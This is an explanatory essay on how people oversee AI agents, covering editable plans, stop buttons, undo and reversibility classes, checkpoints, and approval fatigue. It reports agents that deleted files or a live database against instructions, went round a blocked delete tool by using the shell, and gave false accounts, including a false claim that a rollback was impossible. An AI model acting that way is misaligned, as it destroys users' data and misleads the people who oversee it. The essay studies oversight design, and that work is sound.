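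These were all question-answering tasks. An agent that deletes mail may be easier to check, because its user can look in the bin and spot a booking that was deleted by mistake. But the user can't tell from the bin which newsletters the agent missed. One participant in the third study had the same worry about searches, because single facts were easy to check but it was hard to know whether the agent had looked everywhere.

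The most promising part of the new design was probably the list of assumptions, which participants praised and sometimes used to find errors. In the inbox example, the most valuable line in the trace would be "I treated everything from the airline's offers address as promotional", because a user who read it would immediately know what had gone wrong. However, the agent might not recognise that it was making an assumption, and would then leave it off the list.

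### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that better displays will not be enough, because using an agent erodes the abilities people need to supervise it.

The argument starts with the demands agents place on users, who have to pursue their own goals while also checking the agent's steps, judging whether they are safe and anticipating the consequences. The agent produces plans, explanations and tool results faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified another problem, which she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to step in for the rare, difficult cases. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence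 that AI use weakens critical thinking and particular skills. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train on them, tired users will reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim.

They group their remedies into six kinds:

- Friction at important moments. For example, users might record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
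- Careful choice of decisions. The agent asks only when it needs human judgement, and presents related changes together for review.
- Monitoring of the overseer. An organisation might track whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as often, or plant known errors to see whether they notice.
- Training, including regular practice at doing the job without AI.
- Breaks, rotations between tasks, and shifts.
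- Changes to people's roles, so that overseers know the subject, don't benefit from approving the output, and don't have to meet targets that discourage scrutiny.

This position paper doesn't test the remedies. Its argument is weakest on long-term effects. Some of the evidence on lost skills comes from activities such as writing essays with a chatbot, and the hour-long sessions at Microsoft can't show whether people get worse at supervising agents over several months. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a possibility. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

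Defenders of better tools could argue that clearer explanations would solve most of this. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that an explanation can be wrong or can lead the user to settle on an opinion too early. The third Microsoft study fits their point quite well.

Most of the six remedies require an employer. Someone clearing out their own mail has no employer to organise shifts, but before looking at the agent's proposals, they could list a few senders whose messages must be kept. This takes a minute and would probably have saved the airline confirmations.

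### From pointing back to typing

Shneiderman's second property of direct manipulation was that users point instead of typing syntax. Agents bring typing back, but in ordinary language, so users have no syntax to learn, though they still need to know what to type.

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who had used chatbots but never an agent. Each attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They used Manus or OpenAI's Operator, which has since become part of ChatGPT's agent. The researchers had chosen easy tasks, and most people completed them and were impressed. They still ran into five kinds of difficulty:

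- They couldn't tell what the agent was able to do, or what it needed from them.
- The agent expected trust, for example with passwords, before it had earned any.
- It didn't adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved.
- It produced too much text, and important events were hard to find in it.
- It was bad at recognising when it was stuck or out of its depth.

Several participants thought everything depended on getting the first prompt exactly right, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". Others had preferences they couldn't easily put into words. This is a long-standing argument for direct manipulation, and it still applies when the computer understands English. People wanted to choose flights themselves because price, number of stops, time of day and frequent-flyer miles all affected one another. They wanted to change the slides directly rather than explain what "better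 images" meant.

The study had no comparison group working without an agent, so it can't show whether participants would have been better off doing the tasks by hand. They were also beginners, so some of their confusion would presumably fade with practice.

### How shared planning works

A plan gives users back something they can manipulate directly. In Magentic-UI, a lead agent first asks a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a plan as a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the helper agent that will carry it out. The user can edit a step directly or type a comment, and the lead agent then revises the plan, until the user accepts it. During the run, the lead agent keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If it needs a new plan, it asks the user to approve it.

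Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary language for the steps because people can read and edit it. A plan written as a computer program would allow more complicated instructions, but fewer people could understand it. However, a step in ordinary language can be as vague as the request it came from.

Magentic-UI's most impressive result came from simulated users. On 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, the system answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% when a second AI model played a well-informed user. However, the second model had access to human-written plans for solving each question, and it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that good advice helps an agent, but it doesn't show that ordinary users give good advice.

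The twelve real users were less enthusiastic. They found Magentic-UI easy to use, but only five wanted to use it often. Seven edited the agent's plans to add personal preferences. Many thought the agent followed the plans faithfully, but three were disappointed when it ignored their changes. Four wanted to go back to a completed step, correct it and continue from there.

Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a system for researchers, comes closer to that. It is modelled on computational notebooks, in which a scientist runs a piece of code, inspects the result and then runs the next piece. The agent's plan appears inside the researcher's own document as an editable list. A switch on each step assigns it to the agent or the user, and the agent waits when it reaches a user's step. The user can let the agent run all its steps, run them one at a time, or press "Pause after this step". Users can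 also change the results of a step. If the agent returns a list of papers, for instance, they can remove irrelevant ones and add others before the next step uses the list.

Sixteen researchers tried both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window connected to the same agent. On a five-point scale, their median rating for ease of steering was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. The two did not differ significantly in ease of use or in how useful the results were. With Cocoa, people spent 34% of the session just looking at output, compared with 54% for chat. Of the 86 completed steps, they edited 28 and reassigned 15.

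In those sessions, most people gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more of the work for themselves, especially writing, close reading and strategic decisions. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main new idea.

So people felt more in control, but they didn't get noticeably better results. *CogInstrument* (2026), which let users edit a graph of the model's reasoning, had a similar outcome. Users' median rating of their control over how the system captured their reasoning rose from 4 to 6, but mental effort also increased. Several people hardly edited the graph and used it mainly to check that the model had understood them.

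### An editable plan for the inbox

Cocoa's agent mostly produced lists and text, so users could run a step again without doing any harm. The inbox request has side effects, and its plan has to take them into account. Combining Magentic-UI's format with Cocoa's division of labor, it might look like this:

| Step | Who | Title | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | List promotional mail older than six months | Group it by sender. Put receipts, bookings and tickets in a separate list. |
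| 2 | User | Check the groups | Untick every sender whose mail should stay. |
| 3 | Agent | Move the ticked groups to the bin | One sender at a time. Do not empty the bin. |
| 4 | Agent | List unread newsletters | Show the sender, the latest subject line and when the user last opened one. |
| 5 | User | Choose which newsletters to leave | Tick them in the list. |
| 6 | Agent | Unsubscribe | If a page asks for anything besides the email address, skip it and report it. |
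| 7 | Agent | Show the result | Contents of the bin by sender, pages skipped and assumptions made. |

The user can add "keep anything from an airline" to step 1. If they don't remember the airline then, they have a second chance at step 2, where its name appears in the list. Grouping messages by sender matters because nobody will look through 3,140 messages, but those messages might come from only 80 senders. Unsubscribing comes near the end because the user may not be able to reverse it.

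Without steps 2 and 5, the plan would be quicker and look just as sensible, but the booking confirmations could end up in the bin. Users can learn from the plan what the agent intends to do with "promotional mail", but to know which messages it will count as promotional, they need to see the messages, or at least the senders.

The plan also requires some effort from the user. Two interruptions are reasonable for a job that would otherwise take an evening, but not for deleting a single newsletter. Someone who runs the plan every month might remove step 2 after a few successful runs, but that would be risky because next month's mail could include a new sender.

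### Taking over

Liang and colleagues list four ways a user can intervene while an agent is running: stopping or pausing it, taking over, demonstrating what to do, and returning to an earlier step. Taking over is the closest to direct manipulation, because users operate the website themselves. In Magentic-UI, a user who clicks in the agent's browser gets control immediately, and the interface prompts them to tell the agent about anything they change. People took over to correct errors, to enter private information, and sometimes because they were curious about something on the page.

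Handing control back to people works only if they understand what is happening. In the study by Shome and colleagues, Operator repeatedly prompted people to "Take Over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides. Some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me." The request would have been clearer with an explanation that the agent needed a login and would continue with the slides afterwards.

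Failures were even harder to interpret. Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many people didn't realise anything had failed. Some blamed their own computer or themselves. A user can't decide whether to take over if "working", "waiting for you" and "stuck" all look the same.

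Participants also asked for simpler controls. One wanted a pause button "if it's going off the rails", and another wanted a stop button to limit how long the agent worked on each prompt. Manus let people send new instructions while it was working, but some hesitated because they thought a message might make it lose its progress.

### What a stop button can guarantee

A stop button can guarantee at most that the agent will start no new actions after its program registers the click, and only if the program itself stops calling tools. If the button only sends the model a "stop" message, the user has to rely on the model to follow it.

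The guarantee weakens as the agent works faster. If the agent moves five messages a second to the bin and the user needs four seconds to notice a mistake and click the stop button, twenty more messages will have gone. If the agent has sent the mail service a single command covering all 3,140 messages, there may be nothing left to stop. Smaller batches make the button more useful but the job slower, which is why step 3 of the inbox plan handles one sender at a time.

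Parallel work makes stopping harder. A user may have several tasks running, and one agent may have passed work to others. "Stop" could mean this step, this task or everything, and the button should specify which. To stop everything, the program has to reach every helper agent and cancel any jobs they have scheduled. The shutdown timer in OpenAI's 2025 rules would be a useful backstop, since a helper agent that didn't receive the stop command would still shut down when the timer ran out.

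Stopping an agent can't recall a form it has already submitted, and can leave a job half done. An agent interrupted while booking a trip may have bought the flights but not reserved the hotel. Shneiderman listed halting and undoing as separate facilities for this kind of automation, and designers should label them separately too, because a user who presses "Cancel" might reasonably expect both. Pausing is also difficult because new mail can arrive or a website can log the user out in the meantime, so the agent should check for such changes before continuing.

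A pause planned in advance gives a stronger guarantee than a stop button. When a step is assigned to the user, as in Cocoa, the program waits there even if nobody is watching, so the user doesn't have to react in time. The stop button is then for problems that nobody foresaw.

After a stop, the user needs to know what has and hasn't happened. For the inbox, the agent might report that 812 messages are in the bin, 2,328 are untouched, and it hasn't unsubscribed from anything or set up any filters. If it had reached step 6, it might have sent an unsubscribe form without receiving a reply. It should list that form as "unknown", because the newsletter's website may have processed the request even though the agent stopped before seeing the confirmation.

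## Which of an agent's actions can be undone?

After stopping an agent, the user still has to deal with what it has already done. An agent can usually reverse a change exactly if the change stayed inside one program and nobody else has acted on it since. Sending an email or submitting a form can't be reversed, though a further action may make up for the effect.

### Undo inside one program

Programs implement undo in two main ways. Some add the inverse of each user action to a stack, and the undo command runs the one on top. Others save copies of the document and restore an earlier one. Inverse operations take up little space, but a programmer has to write a correct one for every command. Saved copies work for any command, but restoring one also removes any changes anyone has made since.

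A plain stack allows only *linear undo*, which reverses actions from newest to oldest. Suppose the inbox agent bins mail from a clothes shop, then from an airline, then from a charity. To get the airline's messages back with linear undo, the user has to restore the charity's messages too. *Selective undo* can reverse the airline step alone, but the program has to check whether any later action depends on that step. If the agent created a folder and then filed messages in it, the program can't remove the folder without putting the messages somewhere else.

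Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists.
2. Whoever is undoing the action can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Moving a message to the user's own bin meets all three conditions. Submitting an unsubscribe form fails the second, because only the newsletter's owner controls the list of subscribers. Sending an email fails the third, even if the sender keeps a perfect copy. A detailed log of the agent's steps helps only with the first condition.

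### Compensating actions

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addressed a version of this problem in databases, where long transactions delayed shorter ones that needed the same data. It proposed breaking a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence succeeds or *compensating* transactions make amends for the part that finished. More generally, a *compensating action* is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund or a correction email.

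An agent arranging a work trip to London might follow this saga:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy flights for $900 | Cancel them and pay a $75 fee |
| 2 | Reserve a hotel room | Cancel the reservation |
| 3 | Email the dates to a colleague in London | Send a correction |
| 4 | Book a meeting room | None needed, because this step fails |

If no meeting room is free and the user gives up on the trip, the agent sends the correction, cancels the hotel and then cancels the flights. It works in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones. For example, the hotel might have given a discount to people with a flight booking.

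The user has no trip and has lost $75. The colleague has received two emails and may have rearranged their week after the first. In a saga, other people can see the effect of each step as soon as it finishes, so they can act on it before anyone knows whether the whole sequence will succeed.

Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, warns that compensation may not return data to its original state. The steps required also differ between applications, which is a problem for an agent meant to work on any website. Compensation can also fail halfway, so Microsoft recommends steps that are safe to repeat. For example, if an agent sends the same cancellation twice, the airline should charge only one fee.

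Timing can also cause problems. arc42's *Saga Pattern*, a reference page for software architects, gives the example of a charge that seems to time out, is refunded, and then goes through. An agent faces the same risk if it stops before a website confirms an unsubscribe request. arc42 also warns against sending an email or paying out money too early in the sequence. Such a step should be the point of no return or come after it. In the London example, the agent should have emailed the colleague last, since it wouldn't have to correct an email it hadn't sent.

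### Two systems of reversibility classes

A *reversibility class* is a label saying whether someone can restore what an action changed exactly, can only compensate for it, or can't recover it at all. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes, while Waghmare and Sufi use five:

| What recovery requires | Four classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the action changed nothing | Idempotent | R0, no effect |
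| Putting the earlier state back | Reversible | R1, restorable |
| A further action with an acceptable result | Compensable | R2, compensable at a limited, knowable cost |
| Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | No separate class | R3, hard to recover |
| Nothing works | Irreversible | R4, irreversible |

Zhai and colleagues call the harmless class of actions "idempotent," meaning that they leave the outside world unchanged, as reading a file does. The name is confusing because engineers normally use it for an action that has the same effect whether it is done once or many times, like the airline cancellation.

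The paper considers users who change their minds while the agent is working. The program can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point, but it can't always return the world to an earlier state. If a new instruction conflicts with a reversible action, the agent can easily undo that action. If it conflicts with a compensable one, the user suffers some loss however good the model is, and if it conflicts with an irreversible one, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instruction. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so this is hardly a discovery, but it means that a smarter model won't fix the problem. Designers have to provide tools whose actions are easier to undo, or arrange the work so that irreversible steps come late.

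Zhai and colleagues also define a *reversibility ratio* for a task:

ρ = (number of idempotent or reversible tools) ÷ (number of tools available)

Suppose the inbox agent has seven tools: search, read, archive, move to bin, empty the bin, submit a web form and send mail. The first four are idempotent or reversible, so the ratio of such tools to all tools is 4/7, or 0.57. Removing the tools for emptying the bin and sending mail raises it to 4/5, or 0.8. A designer can calculate this ratio before the agent does anything.

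The ratio counts an agent's tools but ignores how often the agent uses each one. Zhai and colleagues conclude from it that at least 1 − ρ of the agent's actions should carry unavoidable costs, which would be 43% for the seven-tool inbox agent. But if the agent moves 3,140 messages to the bin one at a time and submits 40 unsubscribe forms, the true share is about 1%. The formula holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often, which few agents do. The ratio also gives a harmless web form the same weight as an email that reveals a secret.

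Zhai and colleagues' method for handling a change of mind is more useful. The program finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction and returns to the point just before it. It reverses or compensates for the actions after that point, then makes a new plan. They tested this on three simulated jobs (planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report), and a separate AI model scored the results out of five.

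| Response to the new instruction | Average score | Finished actions thrown away per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Accept it but reverse nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |

The last two methods differ greatly in how much work they wasted, but the gap in their scores could easily be due to chance. However, these tests did not require a real airline to accept a cancellation.

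The two systems classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. The right label depends on the mistake. A correction works well enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it gave out the user's phone number. R4 is the safer label for setting permissions, since nobody knows in advance which mistake the agent will make. After a mistake, "compensable" is more helpful because it prompts someone to send the correction.

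### The inbox, step by step

Neither paper classifies this particular job, but applying their definitions gives roughly the following:

| Step | Four classes | Five classes | What the user can get back | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Reversible | R1 | The message, in the inbox | Nothing |
| Delete (move to the bin) | Reversible | R1 until the bin empties | The message, in its old folder | Nothing, if the user acts in time |
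| Empty the bin | Irreversible | R4, or R3 if the mail provider or an administrator can restore messages | Usually nothing | The messages are gone |
| Unsubscribe | Compensable | R2 if the user can sign up again | Future issues | The user has missed some issues, and the sender has whatever the agent typed into the form |
| Send | Compensable | R4 | Nothing, though a correction may help | The recipient has read the message |

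Some of these labels change with circumstances. Deleting an email can't be undone once the mail service empties the bin, and sending one can be undone during Gmail's short delay. Unsubscribing moves from R2 to R4 if the form takes the user's phone number, because Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by its worst effect. They therefore classify each call by its details, and put any tool they don't recognise in R4.

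Even reading can have an effect, because many mail programs mark a message as read when someone opens it. An agent that opens unread newsletters to look for the unsubscribe link may erase the only record of which newsletters the user never reads. The agent should first save a list of the unread newsletters.

One possible rule is that an agent should avoid anything it can't reverse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule close to this. Its program looks for a way to reverse each change and scores each reversing step between 0 and 1. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step makes the score zero. The program blocks any change that scores below 0.8.

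They tried it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from 0.29 to 0.47 on the airline tasks, perhaps because blocking stopped some of its many mistakes. Qwen3.5-27B, a stronger model, fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on the shop tasks. These scores don't measure how much harm the rule prevented. But customers often want something irreversible, and an agent that refuses has failed them, so an action's class alone isn't enough to decide whether the agent should go ahead.

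### What tool annotations leave out

An agent's program can use tool annotations to assign these classes. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting tools to models. MCP lets a tool's developer label it with hints such as "read-only", "destructive" or "open-world" (meaning that the tool reaches outside systems). The MCP specification says these hints are untrusted unless they come from a trusted source.

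Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with their own registry, which classifies 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They found comparable hints for 481 tools and translated them into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and other open-world tools became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and non-destructive ones became R1.

The hints and the registry agreed on 363 tools and differed on 118, or about a quarter. The hints gave a higher class for 85 of those and a lower one for 33. No combination of hints translates into R2, so all 13 compensable tools were misclassified by the registry's standard. An annotation can mark a tool as destructive, but it can't record that the user can cancel within a day for a fee. More worryingly, ten tools that the registry classes as irreversible had hints that marked them as read-only. If a program asked for permission before running any tool classed R2 or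 higher, switching from the registry to the hints would let 20 more tools run without permission and make the program ask unnecessarily about 41 others.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with help from AI, however, and still call its labels drafts. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. These ratings matched the registry's for only 75 tools and were higher for 67. The sample included all 31 tools labeled R1 in the registry, but Sufi gave only two tools that rating.

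Part of the disagreement is about who might have noticed the change. If a colleague could have seen the change to a shared file before the agent restored it, the change arguably wasn't fully reversible. On that strict reading, almost no change in a shared system can be undone exactly. Exact undo is already rare in the registry, where 115 of the 203 tools that change something are R4.

### When undo destroys someone else's work

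Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery works in practice. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, and in some versions another person edited it afterwards. The researchers tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. One was merging, which compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file.

| After the agent's edit | Put the saved copy back | Put it back only if nothing has changed since | Merge |
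|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Their work is lost | File left alone for a person to sort out | Agent's edit removed, their work kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Their work is lost | File left alone for a person to sort out | File left alone for a person to sort out |

Every method worked when nobody else touched the file, so a team that tests undo only under those conditions will miss the problem.

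Most programmers use Git to record versions of their files as a series of commits, and one common way to undo a commit is to step the project back by one. When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, trying to undo the agent's commit this way removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. Linear undo reverses the newest action, which may be the wrong one when two parties are adding to the same history.

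In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table removed the row too, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started. A check that compared only the states before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on software that the agent doesn't control. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved drafts and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in an editor that supports formatting was lost in all three. "Close tab" therefore has no single correct class. Many webmail services save drafts on a server, which would help preserve them, but the experiment didn't cover that.

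The experiments used cases chosen to probe particular weaknesses, with only two or four sample texts for each. They show how undo can fail but don't measure how often it does.

### Checkpoints and rewind

Few systems in the research literature can undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 27 had any rollback mechanism. The 27 include three different kinds of rollback: restoring the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished job, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say the last kind is even rarer. Their survey covers one research area and excludes commercial products, some of which offer a form of undo.

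Coding agents are the main example. A *checkpoint* is a saved state that the user can return to, which is often called rewinding. Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code in September 2025. The program saved the code before each change the agent made, and the user could rewind the code, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic's announcement, checkpoints covered Claude's own edits but not the user's edits or anything done by shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Anthropic recommended using version control, such as Git, alongside checkpoints.

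Checkpoints that leave out shell commands have a large gap, because a single command can delete a folder. A checkpoint on the user's computer also can't undo changes on a website. If the user rewinds the conversation to before the agent submitted a form, the website still has the form, but the agent's context no longer mentions it, so the agent may submit it again. To prevent this, the program should keep a record of outside effects that survives a rewind.

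Version control also has gaps, which *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes. Git tracks only selected files inside a project, and it skips files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete. Some filesystems can return a whole disk to an earlier state, but doing so may discard the user's own unrelated work.

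Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that tries to close these gaps. It stores the agent's changes separately but shows the agent the files as if the changes had already been made. The real files stay as they were until the user reviews and commits the changes, and the agent can't commit them. A journal lists each file that the agent replaces, deletes or renames, along with what was there before. The system also marks a saved state after each command, so the agent can inspect what the command did and go back if it went wrong.

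On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject it before committing. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time with or without YoloFS.

YoloFS works largely by delaying the real effect of an action, as Gmail does with sent mail. Delay doesn't work for reading a secret, because the agent has the information as soon as it opens the file, so YoloFS blocks access to sensitive files until the user decides. It also covers only files, so if the agent submits an unsubscribe form, the form is sent immediately.

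### How agents damage files, and who gets them back

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS after studying 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and the rest pointed out weaknesses. Where the report made clear whether recovery was possible, the outcomes were as follows:

| Recovery | Share of reports |
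|---|---|
| Easy, for example with Git | 31% |
| Possible with a lot of work, for example from backups | 29% |
| Part of the data lost for good | 17% |
| All of the data lost for good | 23% |

Some permanent loss occurred in 40% of cases. Most users noticed the damage at once, but some found out only later. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, it gave a false account, which in one case included invented steps for recovering the data.

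The model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports. Sometimes it pursued the wrong goal, as when an agent deleted files the user had asked it to archive. In other cases the goal was correct but the agent ran the wrong command. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", a character that also stands for the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead. In 28 reports, the user's instructions had dropped out of the agent's context during a long session.

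The software around the model contributed even more often, in 218 reports. In a typical failure, it blocked the agent's delete tool but left the shell open, so the agent deleted the file with a shell command. The user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 reports, mostly where people had switched approval off.

These figures don't measure how often agents damage files. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the share of permanent losses is probably lower in ordinary use. The reports come mostly from programmers, who are more likely than most people to use version control.

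In one widely reported case, an agent wrongly said that its action could not be undone. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, although he had told it to make no more changes without permission. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

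Lemkin could have lost the data for good by believing the agent. A list of available backups, like a count of deleted messages, should come from the system that holds the data, not from the model.

### The case against a partial undo

The opposite fault is an undo button that appears to reverse more than it does. Suppose the inbox agent has moved 3,140 messages to the bin and sent 40 unsubscribe forms, and the user clicks "Undo". The inbox looks as it did before, so the user reasonably assumes that the whole job is reversed. They may not discover for weeks that the newsletters have stopped. Without the button, they might have gone through the forms and signed up again for the newsletters they wanted.

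The promise can also do harm earlier. Someone who believes that they can take everything back has less reason to check the plan.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype designed to avoid misleading people in this way. TaskVM operates ordinary applications through their screens and marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. When the user asks for a rollback, it first shows which finished steps it can restore and which effects it can't compensate for automatically. It then reverses what it can by clicking through the applications, sends cancellation messages where those would help, and locks the irreversible items with a label explaining why.

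In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that called for it. Two comparison agents had no restore function, so they failed all such trials, three for one and five for the other. TaskVM did much better, but a user would be unwise to rely on a restore function that failed in two of six trials.

Yang and colleagues also had 37 people compare TaskVM with a chat interface, using replayed runs so that the agent's results were the same in both. People felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM and trusted it more. This is good if the recovery options are accurate, but trust rose even though the agent did no better, and a misleading undo button might well raise it too.

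Designers can still offer undo when it reverses only some of an agent's actions. Getting 3,140 messages back is very useful, even if the unsubscribe forms have already been sent. But it is a mistake to label the button "Undo" without saying what it won't reverse. For the inbox, the button could read "Restore 3,140 messages", with a line underneath saying that 40 unsubscribe requests will stand, and a link to sign up again for each newsletter.

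## Does asking for consent before each side effect protect users?

Nobody can unsend an email once it has arrived, so most agents first show the user an *approval prompt*, a request for permission to take one specific action. Approval prompts stop some harmful actions, but far fewer than designers might hope. When Anthropic tested 1,053 people in 2026, about six in seven approved a clearly dangerous command.

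### What a valid approval needs

A click on "Allow" is real consent only if the user noticed the request, understood what would happen, and could have refused.

People can fail to notice a request for consent, or notice it without understanding it. Android phones used to list an app's permissions on a screen just before installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users about these screens and observed 25 others in a laboratory. They reported in *Android Permissions* (2012) that 17% of each group paid attention to the permissions. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

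Refusing can also be hard. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) randomly varied the cookie banners people saw and found that hiding some options behind extra clicks strongly affected what people chose. Refusing an agent's request is usually more of a burden than an extra click, because the job may stop or the user may have to explain what to do instead. Some products make this easier with prompts that let the user edit an action before approving it, or attach a comment (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 2026). For example, if a newsletter's unsubscribe form asks for a phone number, the user can tell the agent to unsubscribe but leave that box empty, which is much more useful than a plain "no".

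### What earlier research found

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in people's attention after many approval prompts. It is a form of habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often one sees it, which researchers had documented well before agents existed. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of a privacy tool and concluded that people accept more blindly the more a dialog resembles a familiar licence agreement. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), which reports experiments with cookie notices, starts from the observation that such notices had quickly worn people out. Some browser warnings worked better. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25 million browser warnings and found that people ignored only 9% to 23% of those about malicious sites. But they ignored 70.2% of Chrome's warnings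 about faulty security certificates, and dismissed the most common kind fastest. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 people for three weeks as they installed phone apps. At first, participants refused 87% of the apps that asked for risky permissions. By the end, they refused 55% if the warning always looked the same and 76% if its appearance kept changing.

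Warnings about malicious sites had the advantage of being rare for most people and nearly always right, whereas an agent's approval prompts are frequent and mostly concern harmless actions. People in Vance and colleagues' study saw about five warnings a day, but Claude Code can prompt a programmer for dozens or hundreds of decisions.

### The experiment with a planted command

For the test published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

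Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Early in a session about 17% refused, but after 50 or more prompts only about 5% did. (Anthropic's automatic classifier, which can check actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.)

Approval fatigue probably explains some of the fall from 17% to 5%, because Vance and colleagues saw individuals become less careful over time. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. If the testers who click fastest also get through the most prompts, part of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

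Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the failures, though, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They may have already had a habit of clicking "Allow", not understood the command, or assumed that nothing bad could happen in a test. Fewer prompts would help only with the habit, and perhaps slowly.

There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% is the rate for ordinary work. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing approval prompts with automatic checks as the default in its own product. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of 57 people ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their real passwords did.

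People would probably refuse more often on their own projects, but even if they refused three times as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. The testers may have been more careful than ordinary users, because they knew someone was evaluating them and they tested software for a living. Someone clearing out an inbox is less likely to recognise a dangerous command.

### How people treat prompts in everyday use

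In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%.

A 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. To judge the reviewers, we would need to know whether the 3% they refuse are the right ones, which we can't learn from the approval rate.

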